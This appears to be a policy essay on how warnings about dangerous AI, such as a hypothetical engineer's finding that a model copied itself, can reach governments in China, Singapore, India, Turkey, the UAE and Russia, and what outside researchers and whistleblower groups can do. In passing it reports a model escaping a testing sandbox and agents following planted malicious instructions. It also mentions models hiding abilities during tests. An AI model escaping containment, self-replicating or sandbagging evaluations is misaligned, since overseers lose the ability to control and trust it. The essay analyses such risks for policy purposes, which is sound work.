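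Going to a journalist or posting on social media could be faster, but editors and platforms must obey the censors, and the engineer could no longer claim to have reported in confidence. In July 2025 an anonymous author who claimed to work in Huawei's AI laboratory posted a long essay on GitHub, an American code-sharing site, accusing colleagues of passing off other companies' models as Huawei's own. The laboratory had denied an earlier accusation of copying. The dispute was about honesty rather than safety, but it shows that an employee's complaint can get past the company and the censors if the author stays anonymous and uses a foreign site.

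### Secrets, prison and silence

China, like the United States at federal level, has no general law protecting whistleblowers in private companies. Its penalties for disclosing too much are also harsher. Unlawfully revealing a trade secret can bring up to three years in prison, or ten in the most serious cases. Unlawfully supplying one to a foreign organisation can bring up to five years, and more if the circumstances are serious. The state secrets and espionage laws, which the legislature recently tightened, may apply if an AI model has military or government customers. An engineer may not know in advance whether officials would consider a test result secret.

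Under these laws, an individual employee has almost no way to use foreign evaluators. A researcher's contacts with METR became part of a dispute over his dismissal from OpenAI, but an employee in Shanghai who sent METR the same material without permission could face a criminal case. A confidential report to the CAC would be much easier to defend and would keep the evidence inside the Chinese government. China Media Project adds that the Communist Party's use of AI as a source of national strength places serious constraints on companies and scientists, which a legal right to report would not remove.

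Safety disputes at American developers have become public through resignations on X, lawsuits, leaked letters and congressional inquiries. A dispute in China would have few of these outlets, so the lack of a famous Chinese case is weak evidence that employees there are content. If 20 employees of Chinese developers each raised a serious safety concern in a given year, and each case had a 2% chance of becoming public, the chance of hearing about none of them would be 67% (0.98²⁰). If each case had a 30% chance, as it might in a country with a free press, that figure would fall below 0.1%, and the lack of public cases would be strong evidence that fewer employees had raised concerns.

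Chinese employees may also have had less to report so far. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the "type of risk" that American companies were debating. Xu said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" to "also feel the risks", but he acknowledged the need for balance. Thorbecke thought racing ahead was the wrong answer for both countries. Xu's remark also offers little guidance to an engineer who has already seen a risk, and a Chinese model had escaped a test environment two months before Thorbecke's article.

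### What companies disclose

That model was Kimi K3, made by the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Accounts of the incident differ. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, Kimi K3 bypassed a testing sandbox (an isolated environment) belonging to the British AI Security Institute in August 2026. Thorbecke wrote that it had exploited a loophole in a sandbox during cybersecurity testing, and cited the American company Frontier Security. Both could be right if the American company was using British testing software. Neither account credits Moonshot with disclosing the escape. Outsiders can test an open-weight model without the developer's permission, but not one that a company uses only internally.

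The clearest case of a Chinese developer changing its plans because of a danger also involved hacking. Z.ai announced its model GLM-5.3 in August 2026 but delayed publishing the weights because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The company acknowledged that it could not control how people modified the model once they had the weights, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It presented the model mainly as a help to defenders and offered to scan open-source projects for flaws. Z.ai gave up some of the advantage of an immediate release, but did not say in its public explanation whether an engineer, an executive or a regulator first proposed the delay.

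In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, also signed joint safety commitments through an industry alliance that works closely with CAICT. Scott Singer, quoted by China Media Project, saw "a surprising consensus" between leading developers in the two countries. According to Concordia AI, 13 companies signed further commitments on agents in February 2026. Staff can quote these commitments to a manager, but companies made them voluntarily. Reuters noted that China had not proposed placing independent monitors inside companies, although Chinese standards let developers commission outside assessments.

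DeepSeek has made some of the most candid statements. A recent research paper co-written by its founder and chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, describes the behaviour of agents as potentially "untrustworthy", Thorbecke reported. According to an article published by Tsinghua CISS, Liang and Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie have both discussed artificial general intelligence in public and stressed safety evaluation and responsible deployment. Employees may find it easier to raise a concern that their chief executive has already published. By October 2026, ByteDance had a new safety department and Moonshot had moved to limit Kimi's use in cyberattacks, according to headlines in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*.

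Officials and the public can also learn about AI companies from disclosures required by Hong Kong's stock market. A company applying to list must give investors the information they need to judge its business, and once listed it must promptly disclose news that would materially affect its share price. MiniMax, for example, disclosed in its prospectus a copyright lawsuit by Disney and other film studios. A break-in by a company's AI agents could count as price-sensitive news if it led to lawsuits or lost customers. A model that had copied itself without harming anyone might be far more dangerous but have no obvious effect on the share price, especially if few people knew about it.

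### Can a central state act faster?

People who work on Chinese AI policy sometimes argue that a slow start matters less in China because the state can move quickly once its leaders are convinced. There is good evidence that it can. The CAC published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, and the final version took effect four months later. The EU took more than three years to bring its AI Act into force. In November 2020, Chinese regulators stopped the record share offering of the financial company Ant Group two days before trading was due to start. In July 2021, the CAC ordered app stores to remove the taxi app Didi less than a week after the company listed in New York.

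The government also responded quickly to OpenClaw, a popular AI agent that users install themselves. The industry ministry's vulnerability database issued a warning on 5 February 2026, and the national cybersecurity response team and the security ministry followed in March. According to Concordia AI, TC260 then drafted a guide to installing, using and removing the agent safely. The officials' task was easy in one respect, because outsiders could see OpenClaw's flaws and ordinary users could follow the advice.

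Enforcement has been less impressive over longer periods. Registration had been compulsory since August 2023, but unregistered services were still among the first targets when the CAC began a three-month campaign against AI misuse in April 2025. Officials announced that in the first phase they had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products and removed about 960,000 items of content. Finding so many offending products in a few weeks suggests that earlier enforcement was probably lax. Towards the end of the year, the CAC was concentrating on abuses such as impersonation with AI, according to *China TMT*, a newsletter from the law firm Bird & Bird.

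Campaigns suit violations that local officials can count. An office can report how many fake videos it removed, but it has no comparable figure for preventing a model from escaping. Companies learn the same priorities. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* found that people in the Chinese industry were still thinking mainly about registration, content compliance and American chip restrictions.

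Leaders must also agree on what they want. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, from May 2026, said AI safety had risen much higher on Beijing's agenda but the government had not made up its mind. Even a clear decision needs agencies that can carry it out. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, on US-China talks, argues that without agencies able to test models, set thresholds and authorise the next step, leaders' support "produces a channel rather than a process". The Ant and Didi decisions required no such tests, because officials already knew which company they wanted to stop and how to stop it.

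Unlike the British and American testing institutes, the CAC can withhold registration. If a provincial official believed the engineer, the official could ask to delay the public launch while the Shanghai AI Laboratory repeated the test. The company could still use the model internally, which is where the engineer saw it copy itself.

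## Hybrid regimes, the Gulf states and Russia

China's regulators can give orders to companies that build some of the world's leading models, but most governments cannot. Singapore, India, Turkey, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Russia mostly buy foreign models, host them in local data centres or adapt models that anyone can download. Officials there may believe a warning about a model but have no authority over the company that trained it.

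Among these five countries, some channels may work better where the regime is less free. Singapore restricts protest more tightly than India does, but its officials are better equipped to test a model. A well-placed scientist in Abu Dhabi may be able to reach a major investor in several American AI developers, which few scientists in Ankara could do. The evidence for Turkey, the UAE and Russia is thin. It consists mainly of laws, official appointments and prosecutions in other fields, and includes hardly any known warnings about AI.

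### Singapore

In 2024 Singapore's government made a research centre at Nanyang Technological University its AI safety institute, so the people who test models for the state work alongside academics. The institute's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Report* (2026) describes an exercise in which participants from 14 countries tried to make AI applications leak data in English and regional languages. Protection was often inadequate in languages other than English. The institute has also worked with its South Korean counterpart to test whether AI agents can do routine office work without leaking data.

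Singapore gets much of its other advice by inviting foreign scientists to agree on research priorities. More than 100 experts from 11 countries met in 2025 and produced the first Singapore Consensus, according to the OECD's *Strengthening global AI Safety*. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), Singapore's media and telecommunications regulator, says in *International Scientific Exchange* that countries need to cooperate to make the best use of limited resources.

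More than 100 people from 13 countries attended the second meeting, in May 2026. The writers drafted *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) from the *International AI Safety Report* and similar work, sent it to the participants and revised it over several rounds until it covered points of broad agreement. The 14-member steering committee included Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and an IMDA official, and IMDA staff helped coordinate the writing. Singapore's regulators therefore heard the experts' arguments during drafting, without scientists having to find an official willing to read the text.

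Several of the priorities apply to the engineer's finding about the self-copying model. Casper and Mindermann call for tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested, secure access for independent testers, and clear limits on a model's ability to undermine human control. They also want outside authorities to know when a developer's internal use of a model crosses a regulatory threshold. An IMDA official who had followed these discussions would probably understand the engineer's logs quickly.

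However, the document covers only technical research and is, in its own words, "not a policy document". Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei contributed as individuals. It is much easier for competitors to agree that tests should improve than to agree to delay a release. The contributors did write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives and accountability to use them. They left governments to decide what form the incentives and accountability should take.

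The public route is much narrower. IMDA also houses the office that administers a 2019 law on online falsehoods, which lets a minister order someone to attach a correction to a statement the minister considers false, or to remove it. The person can appeal to a court only after asking the minister to reconsider. Newspapers need a government permit. Even a single protester needs a police permit, except at one designated park, where foreigners may not take part. The ruling party won 87 of the 97 elected seats in parliament in 2025, so opposition members can ask a minister about a warning but cannot force an inquiry.

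Singapore has no general whistleblower law, although its stock exchange requires listed companies to have a whistleblowing policy. An engineer there would probably do best to approach the institute or IMDA privately. If officials decided not to act, perhaps to avoid offending a large foreign investor, the engineer would have few ways to pressure them.

### India

India announced its own AI safety institute in January 2025. Universities and companies take on projects for a central hub, a structure known as hub-and-spoke, according to IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025). The institute works on tests and standards but is not a regulator. Opinions differ on how much it has achieved. The government magazine New India Samachar (2026) described it as building trust in AI among universities, startups and officials. Seven months later, a Hindustan Times opinion article, *India must urgently get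 its own AI Safety Institute* (2026), wrote as if India still needed one. A professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Jodhpur said India lacked its own benchmarks, according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026).

In India, expert advice passes through two new bodies. The AI Governance and Economic Group brings ministries together to develop national policy, according to Digital India's *Government Constitutes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)*. A committee of experts, announced on 13 April 2026, advises the group. Tech Observer reported that the committee would track AI developments abroad and identify gaps in regulation. The committee includes professors from two Indian Institutes of Technology and representatives of three industry associations, and its chair is the top civil servant in the IT ministry, according to IAPP's *Notes from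 the Asia-Pacific region*. A professor on the committee can therefore warn a senior official in person. But that official chairs the committee and belongs to the ministry that promotes the AI industry, so a warning the ministry dislikes may go no further.

On 8 October 2026, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within 30 days, as Aryan (2026) reported in *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw*. The paper had not appeared by 6 December. The ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). The ministry is evidently aware of these developments, but the delay is the only visible effect they have had on the paper so far.

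The Parliament of India's *Whistle Blowers Protection Act, 2014* (2014) is not in force because no government has announced the start date it requires. Ministers say they must first amend the Act to prevent disclosures that threaten India's sovereignty, according to Business Standard's *Changes in Whistle Blowers Protection Act not part of current session* (2024). The lower house passed an amendment in 2015, but it lapsed in 2019.

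The courts have been reluctant to intervene in such cases. Mohan recounts in *The Act notification veto* that in 1981 the Supreme Court refused to order the government to bring part of a constitutional amendment into force, although the judges recognised that endless delay could amount to a veto over Parliament. In 1988 the court went slightly further in another case, telling the government to consider within six months whether to start applying a neglected provision. In November 2026 Sanjeev Chaturvedi, a forest service officer, asked the Supreme Court for a framework to protect whistleblowers (Hindustan Times, *IFS Sanjeev Chaturvedi moves SC seeking framework to protect whistleblowers*, 2026).

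Even if the Act were in force, it would do little for an engineer at a private AI company. It covers complaints that a public servant was corrupt or wilfully misused power, so it might apply to an official who concealed a bad test result but would not apply to a company that released a dangerous model.

A company's own promises may protect the engineer better. On 16 October 2026 a court in Bengaluru awarded about 37.8 million rupees (roughly $400,000) to Naveen Kumar Midha, whom the insurance broker Willis Towers Watson had dismissed after he reported suspicious payments. The company argued that his contract let it dismiss him with notice, but the judge ruled that it could not use that power to break its own binding policy against retaliation, according to Thyagarajan, in *Bengaluru court awards ₹3.78 crore to whistleblower terminated by Willis Towers Watson*. Employees still have to prove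 that such a policy is binding and applies to them. Midha also waited eight years for the judgment, which few engineers could count on being able to do.

### Turkey

Turkey's industry ministry has led work on the national AI strategy, the state research council TÜBİTAK has an AI institute, and a cybersecurity directorate created in 2025 answers to the president. Parliament set up a research commission on AI in 2024, which took evidence from academics, companies and officials. Such a commission can recommend laws but cannot give orders to companies or ministries. Turkey also signed the Bletchley Declaration. None of the contributors listed by Casper and Mindermann works for a Turkish organisation, which is weak evidence that Turkish experts have fewer links to international safety research than those in India or the UAE.

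Independent experts can discuss AI safety in general terms, and many write about privacy, jobs and regulation. They take a greater risk if they accuse the state or a well-connected company. A 2022 law allows up to three years in prison for publicly spreading false information about security, public order or health to cause fear. Universities offer limited protection, since the president appoints their rectors, and the government dismissed about 6,000 academics by emergency decree after the failed coup of 2016.

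Turkey's 2025 cybersecurity law applies more directly to the engineer. Anyone who knowingly spreads a false claim of a data leak to cause panic or to target an institution faces two to five years in prison. If an engineer in Istanbul posted that a model had copied its files to an outside server, a prosecutor might treat the post as a claim of a data leak. A true claim would not be a crime, but the evidence for it would be in the company's logs. Turkey has no general whistleblower law to protect the engineer.

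The Turkish government can act quickly against AI output it dislikes. In July 2025 an Ankara court blocked some posts by Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, that insulted President Erdoğan. That case was about content, so it offers little evidence of how officials would respond to a model that evaded control. Without more public examples, nobody outside the government can say how often Turkish experts raise such dangers in private or whether ministers listen.

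### The United Arab Emirates

In the UAE, the same person can help govern the country, invest in AI companies and be their customer. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the president's brother and national security adviser, chairs Abu Dhabi's council on AI and advanced technology. He also chairs G42, the country's leading AI company, and MGX, a state-backed fund that has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. G42 is building a large data centre in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI. The country also has its own AI developers and an AI university, both with close ties to the state.

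A scientist whom Sheikh Tahnoon trusts could therefore reach a security official, a developer and an investor in one conversation. This overlap makes a warning more likely to fail completely, but if it succeeds, every institution can act on it together. Suppose three separate people hold these posts, and each independently has a 30% chance of accepting a warning. The chance that at least one accepts it is about 66% (1 − 0.7³), but the chance that all three do is under 3%. If one person holds all three posts, both chances are 30%.

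Few people have this kind of access. Those most likely to have it are the heads of G42 and the AI university, senior government advisers and executives of foreign partners. A G42 employee contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, so international safety research evidently reaches the company, but it is unknown whether it reaches the chairman.

An ordinary engineer is much more exposed. Most workers in the UAE are foreigners, and many could lose their residency if they lose their jobs, although some skilled staff hold long-term visas that do not depend on an employer. A 2021 law punishes spreading false news online with at least a year in prison. Abu Dhabi's financial free zone, which has its own courts, introduced whistleblower protection in 2024, but it applies to reports of financial crime and breaches of the zone's rules. It would probably not cover a warning about a lawful but dangerous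 model.

Sheikh Tahnoon's power over American developers also has limits. A minority investor can ask difficult questions but usually cannot delay a release. The host of a data centre could cut off its electricity, but the developer might move the work to another country. The United States controls exports of the advanced chips these data centres need, so the UAE has reason to avoid a quarrel with American companies or officials.

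### Russia

Russian engineers take a serious risk if they tell foreigners about a danger. Since 2023 the maximum sentence for treason has been life imprisonment, and a person can commit treason without revealing a state secret. The offence includes advising or otherwise helping a foreign organisation in activities against Russia's security, and this wording gives prosecutors wide discretion. A separate offence of "confidential cooperation" with foreigners against Russia's security carries up to eight years in prison.

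Russian scientists cannot rely on official clearance to protect them. In 2022 and 2023 the authorities arrested three specialists in hypersonic flight from one institute in Novosibirsk. Their colleagues protested in an open letter that the institute had checked the men's papers and talks for restricted information. They wrote that they no longer knew how to do their jobs. Courts later sentenced two of the men to 14 and 15 years. AI scientists may face less danger, because most AI research has less obvious military uses than hypersonic flight, but they could not be sure of that before talking to a foreign evaluator such as METR.

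The justice ministry can also label someone a "foreign agent" if it decides they are under foreign influence, even if they have received no foreign money. They must then put the label on what they publish, and the law bars them from official advisory and expert bodies. A scientist who talks to foreigners could therefore lose access to Russian officials as well. The state approves some contacts abroad. For example, a Russian sits on the UN's scientific panel on AI. But someone who speaks with the state's permission is unlikely to reveal what it wants to hide.

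Inside Russia, the best-placed advisers probably work for state-linked institutions. Sberbank, a leading AI developer, is majority state-owned, and President Putin often speaks at its annual AI conference. The Ivannikov Institute in Moscow studies how to make AI systems trustworthy. Both have the skills to check an engineer's finding and may have access to ministers, but there is little public evidence that either has warned ministers about loss of control of AI. As in China, the lack of public warnings is only weak evidence that nobody is worried.

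### What a country can do about a foreign model

India faced this problem in April 2026, after Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability. Indian ministers called in banks and regulators to discuss the danger, according to OECD's *Indian Government Urges Banks to Prepare for AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026). The ministers could order work on India's own systems without asking anyone abroad. In May, Bloomberg Government's *Mythos Risk Prompts India to Test for Financial Software Flaws* (2026) reported that Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services were among the companies checking financial and government software. Regulation Asia reported another domestic measure in *India Bars Banks from Using Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Security Fears*.

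But the testers had no access to Mythos itself and used another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, according to Outlook Business' *Infosys, TCS Join India's Mythos AI Risk Assessment*. Opus could help them find and repair flaws, but a clean result could not rule out flaws that only Mythos would find. Free Press Journal's *India In Talks With US, Anthropic To Get Mythos' Early Access* reported that India had to negotiate access with both Anthropic and the American government. Officials also reportedly asked Anthropic to host its models in India, according to Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos triggers call for sovereign AI infrastructure in India* (2026). MyInd's *India secures early access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI for critical sectors* later reported that the talks had succeeded. Anthropic could not decide on access alone, so India also needed an assurance from Washington.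 In June Washington assured India that it would not abruptly cut off access to American AI, according to OECD's *US Assures India of Continued Access to Advanced AI Technologies* (2026).

The same division applies to other dangers.

| Concern | What the country can do itself | What it needs from the developer |
|---|---|---|
| A model can find flaws in national software | Test and repair the software | Early access to the model |
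| A local bank's AI agent exceeds its limits | Order the bank to disconnect it | The cause, and a corrected model |
| A chatbot produces illegal content | Block the service or fine the company | Changes to the model's output |
| A model hides its abilities during tests | Warn local users and run its own tests | Training records and internal logs |
| A model copies itself inside the developer's offices | Pass on the warning | A halt to internal use and a delayed release |

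With an open-weight model, local engineers can do more of this work themselves, including correcting the model.

Indians disagree about how much their government should regulate AI. In *AI agents raise safety concerns* (Business Standard, 2026), Srinivas Padmanabhuni, of the testing company AiEnsured, calls for a regulator that can demand tests, investigate incidents and delay a release. Chetan Mangalwedhe, who runs the company TalentiFi-X, would make rules binding only on uses such as lending and hiring until an Indian laboratory trains a frontier model. Mangalwedhe's approach suits a country that mostly uses foreign models, and Indian regulators can easily enforce rules on banks and hospitals. But it would do little about the last two dangers in the table, which begin before anyone in India uses the model. Padmanabhuni's regulator could delay a release in India, but the developer could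 keep using the model in its own country.

Governments also differ in how easily they can pass a warning on. Singapore helped found an international network of government AI testers in 2024, so its institute can contact British and American counterparts who may already have the model. India can bargain with access to its large market, and the UAE with its investments, but Turkey has less to offer. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in Russia, and Russian officials would probably find it easier to approach a Chinese developer.

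The table applies the four tests to the most promising domestic channel in each country. The entries for the last three countries are more tentative.

| Country and channel | Who may use it? | What protects them? | Can the receiver judge the evidence? | Can the receiver act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore: safety institute and IMDA | Invited experts, and staff who approach officials privately | Mostly discretion and company policy | Yes, often by testing | On local uses, but rarely on foreign training |
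| India: expert committee and IT ministry | Committee members, and others through them | Company policies that courts may enforce slowly | Partly, as testing capacity is still developing | On local uses, with some bargaining power abroad |
| Turkey: ministries and parliamentary commission | Officials and invited experts | Little beyond ordinary employment law | Unclear | On local services and content |
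| UAE: advisers to the ruling family | A few trusted advisers and executives | Personal standing | Probably, through state-linked laboratories | Widely at home, and as an investor abroad |
| Russia: state-linked companies and institutes | Trusted insiders | Personal standing, which foreign contacts can destroy | Probably, for models they can run | On Russian developers, but hardly on American ones |

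## What outsiders can do

Many of the people who worry about a dangerous AI model live outside the country where decisions about it will be made and have no official role there. These outsiders include researchers, funders, campaign groups, evaluators and foreign governments. They can provide evidence, money or contacts, or apply diplomatic pressure, but they usually need an insider to pass the concern on, and the insider takes most of the risk.

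| Option | How it can help | Main cost to the outsider | Main risk to insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific exchange | Local scientists hear an argument and repeat it to officials | Years of meetings | Suspicion over foreign contacts |
| Repeatable tests | Officials can check a claim without trusting a foreigner | Skilled staff and computing | Low for public models, high if the test relies on a leak |
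| Local explanation | A trusted expert puts the concern in terms officials use | Less control over the wording | Blame for a foreign author's other opinions |
| Help for whistleblowers | Lawyers, money and secure contact make reporting safer | Legal fees | Exposure, and prison in some countries |
| Government contact | A government can give orders to its own companies | Officials' time and political criticism | An inquiry into who supplied the information |

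### Pugwash and Soviet arms control

In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries, including three from the Soviet Union, met in the Canadian village of Pugwash to discuss nuclear weapons. The Pugwash conferences that followed let physicists from both sides of the Cold War argue without committing their governments. A Soviet physicist who was persuaded there could make the case at home to officials who would have dismissed it if it came from an American.

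The political scientist Matthew Evangelista traced the influence of such contacts in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), using Soviet archives, memoirs and interviews. One of his cases is missile defence. At a 1964 conference in India, the American physicists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued that missile defences would speed up the arms race, because each side would build more missiles to overwhelm the other's defences. Many Soviet participants disagreed, and Premier Alexei Kosygin was still arguing for missile defence in 1967. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that strictly limited it. Evangelista partly credits Soviet scientists who had come to accept the Americans' argument and advised their leaders.

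In another case, Mikhail Gorbachev suspended Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985. The United States declined to join the moratorium, and American officials doubted that anyone could verify a test ban. In May 1986 an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place seismometers near the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan. Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Gorbachev, had helped arrange the agreement. The first seismometer was working by July. Evangelista argues that foreign scientists and doctors helped persuade Gorbachev to extend the moratorium despite his generals' objections. The scientists and doctors did not persuade the American government, which kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed its tests in February 1987.

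Evangelista also found that Soviet centralisation made leaders hard to reach but let them act quickly once persuaded. As politics opened up in the late 1980s, foreign groups found more people to talk to, but opponents of arms control found more ways to block it.

Sceptics reply that Soviet leaders used the scientists. The authorities decided who could travel, and the meetings gave them a respectable audience for criticism of American weapons. The leaders also had other reasons to limit missile defences, which were expensive and did not work well. When the physicist Andrei Sakharov urged them in 1967 to accept an American proposal for limits, they refused to let him publish his views.

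However, a leader can use scientists for publicity and still learn from them. The seismometers are better evidence of influence than the conference speeches, because Gorbachev overrode military objections to let foreigners collect data beside a secret site. But the seismometers also brought him a lot of good publicity, so the case does not rule out the sceptics' explanation.

### Scientific dialogues with China

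The International Dialogues on AI Safety follow the Pugwash model closely. Senior Chinese and Western scientists first met at Ditchley Park in England in October 2023, and later in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. Their Beijing statement of March 2024 proposed "red lines" for AI. Among them were rules that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval, or consistently mislead its designers about whether it can cross the other lines. The engineer who found the self-copying model could quote both of these rules.

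Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin, who leads an AI institute at Tsinghua University, have signed the dialogues' statements alongside Western scientists. According to Asia Society, such people have no authority to negotiate but are the most likely source of the technical knowledge and trust that government talks will need. It is harder to show that the statements changed policy. China's latest AI Safety Governance Framework covers similar behaviour, but it cites industry reports and does not mention the dialogues.

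Track 1.5 dialogues include both officials and private experts, while track 2 dialogues involve only private experts. China and Western countries held eight such dialogues on AI between 2022 and the spring of 2024. Participants can try out ideas that a diplomat could not propose without appearing to make an offer.

In April 2026 the American researchers Kelly, Beall and Elmgren spent six days in Shanghai and Beijing discussing loss of control of AI, a trip they described in *Ahead of Beijing* (2026). They spoke at two conferences and met privately with researchers, officials and company representatives. Elmgren explained technical methods for monitoring AI systems, and Kelly presented a method, adapted from intelligence work, for recognising early signs of loss of control. They concluded that there was a basis for structured dialogue, but they were assessing their own trip and did not identify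 a decision that it had changed. Kelly had served twice on the National Security Council staff and Beall had worked on AI at the Pentagon, so they may have been as useful in telling Washington about Chinese concerns as in telling Beijing about American ones.

The best evidence that foreign experts influenced a Chinese institution involves an incentive as well as an argument. Sheehan reports in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* that in 2024, foreign contacts told China it would need its own AI safety institute even to be considered for an invitation to a new international network. This gave the founders of the China AI Safety and Development Association an argument to use with their government.

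Soviet physicists had often worked on the weapons they discussed, but many of the Chinese academics in these dialogues do not work for a frontier developer. They can explain a danger in general but cannot check whether a particular company's model poses it. Meetings cost much less than training a model, but building trust through them takes years, and a new government may abandon the results. Chinese participants also need their employers' approval and may have to account for what they said.

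### Tests that others can repeat

An official who distrusts foreigners can still believe a test that local scientists have repeated. Outside researchers need only enough computing power to run an open-weight model. They can usually buy access to a closed model, but the company can close their account.

Concordia AI launched a public monitoring platform in November 2025. It tests leading models from China, the United States and Europe for cyberattack, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. It runs the same tests on Chinese and American models, so a Chinese official can't easily dismiss the results as an attack on China. But standard tests cannot detect dangers that appear only in a company's private logs or when a model's input contains no signs of a test.

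A test from a rival government is easier to dismiss. The American testing centre CAISI reported in September 2025 that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as leading American ones to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The finding may be correct, but Chinese officials had an obvious reason to suspect its purpose. Asia Society raised a similar concern about CAISI as a partner in talks with China, noting that the centre's expertise is tied to assessments of Chinese models that are sometimes politicised.

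Suppose a Chinese official thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. The official also thinks an American agency would report a danger 90% of the time if it were real and 60% of the time if it were not. A report of danger from the agency would then raise the official's estimate only to 14%. If a Chinese laboratory then repeated the test, the official would expect it to confirm the danger 90% of the time if it were real and 5% of the time if it were not. Its confirmation would raise the estimate from 14% to 75%.

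Outside testers also matter because governments can stop publishing their evaluations. Asia Society noted that in June 2026 administration officials reportedly told CAISI to pause its public evaluation reports while the government implemented the new executive order on AI. Independent groups could continue to publish theirs.

Testing public models puts insiders at little risk. The risk grows if an outsider asks an employee for prompts, logs or an unreleased model. Access is also politically sensitive between governments. Chinese researchers argue that they cannot properly assess a system without access to it, and people in Washington may see this as an attempt to obtain American technology.

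### Local experts and foreign campaigns

A foreign warning about AI may reach Chinese readers even if no one campaigns to spread it. When Anthropic's Dario Amodei published a long essay on the risks of advanced AI in January 2026, a popular Chinese account called AI Era summarised it faithfully the next day, according to AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026). The study covered more than 60 Chinese media sources and found that they generally translated Western essays on AI safety accurately but cut passages about the Communist Party.

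Western evidence has also reached Chinese policy experts. Just before the May 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an influential foreign policy think tank, published an essay on US-China relations. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that the essay cited the *International AI Safety Report* on the rapid progress of AI and warned that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. The citation does not show that the report influenced a decision by Chinese leaders.

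A local expert can fit a warning to the country's regulations as well as translate it. American researchers often ask what the worst possible user could do with an open-weight model, but Chinese regulation applies mainly to the service a company builds with the model, as The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* pointed out. Someone who knows the Chinese rules could explain why a self-copying model is dangerous even if no service uses it yet. They would also know whether to describe the problem as loss of control, cybersecurity or a defect in an AI agent. That choice may determine which ministry reads the memo.

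Methods that help Western campaigners may fail in China. The country's leaders do not have to worry about how voters respond to an open letter, and its censors target calls for collective action. According to The Cognitive Revolution, China also lacks independent nonprofits that can pursue an unpopular idea with one rich donor's money. If a foreign group tried to create one, the nonprofit's staff could look like agents of a foreign cause.

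*My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, a 2023 post on the online forum LessWrong, argued bluntly against exporting Western methods. It found that Chinese AI safety forums consisted mostly of expatriates or people outside China, who wrote in English and repeated Western ideas. It also warned readers not to assume that a professor's statement in a paper meant that Chinese intellectuals took the danger seriously.

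Other contributors to the forum disagreed about what to do instead. One wanted to separate AI safety from effective altruism, a Western movement devoted to doing as much good as possible with limited resources. This contributor thought people in China found effective altruism much stranger than AI safety, which did not seem strange to them but which they would mostly forget after hearing about it. Another thought emotional appeals from Western intellectuals would have little effect, but that China's many leaders with engineering backgrounds might respond to technical arguments.

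These are individual impressions, and some are now out of date. By November 2026 the party's own theory journal had warned that AI might threaten human survival, so Chinese readers and officials can evidently adopt an idea that Western researchers also promote. But the idea reached them through Chinese media, scientists and party journals, which fits the argument that local experts should choose how to present it. The evidence is much weaker for the stronger claim that nothing foreigners publish has any effect.

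Outsiders have to give up some control over their message. A translator who leaves out an attack on the Communist Party may be protecting both the technical argument and their job. A foreign author who insists on including the attack, or publicly criticises the omission, may make future translations less likely.

### Help for whistleblowers

An employee considering reporting a concern may need a lawyer, money, technical advice and a secure way to contact someone. Several nonprofits provide some of these. The AI Whistleblower Initiative connects insiders with independent experts, and The Signals Network offers technology workers legal, psychological and security support. Whistleblower Aid provides free legal help and represented Frances Haugen, who disclosed internal Facebook documents in 2021.

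An employee should usually speak to a lawyer before collecting documents or calling a journalist. The lawyer can work out what kind of report the law protects, who may receive it and whether the employee can leave out trade secrets. Conversations with a lawyer are normally confidential, but those with a campaign group may not be, and a company could later ask a court to make the group disclose them.

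Psst, another nonprofit, lets workers store information in an encrypted "digital safe". If several people from one company describe the same problem, Psst's lawyers can bring them together. This helps employees who would speak up only if they knew they were not alone. Suppose five engineers saw the same failed test, and each independently has a 10% chance of reporting it alone. The chance that at least one reports it is 41%. If each has a 40% chance of using the safe, the chance that at least two do is 66%, and their accounts support each other. The advantage disappears if the company can identify the only five people who saw the test.

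Money can remove some of the pressure to keep quiet. At $600 an hour, 200 hours of a lawyer's work would cost $120,000, which a small defence fund could pay. The same fund would struggle to replace the $900,000 in unvested shares that the engineer in the earlier example could lose. Funders can therefore help more people by paying for early advice than by promising to compensate everyone. Public rules about who qualifies for help would make it harder for a company to claim that a donor had bought an accusation.

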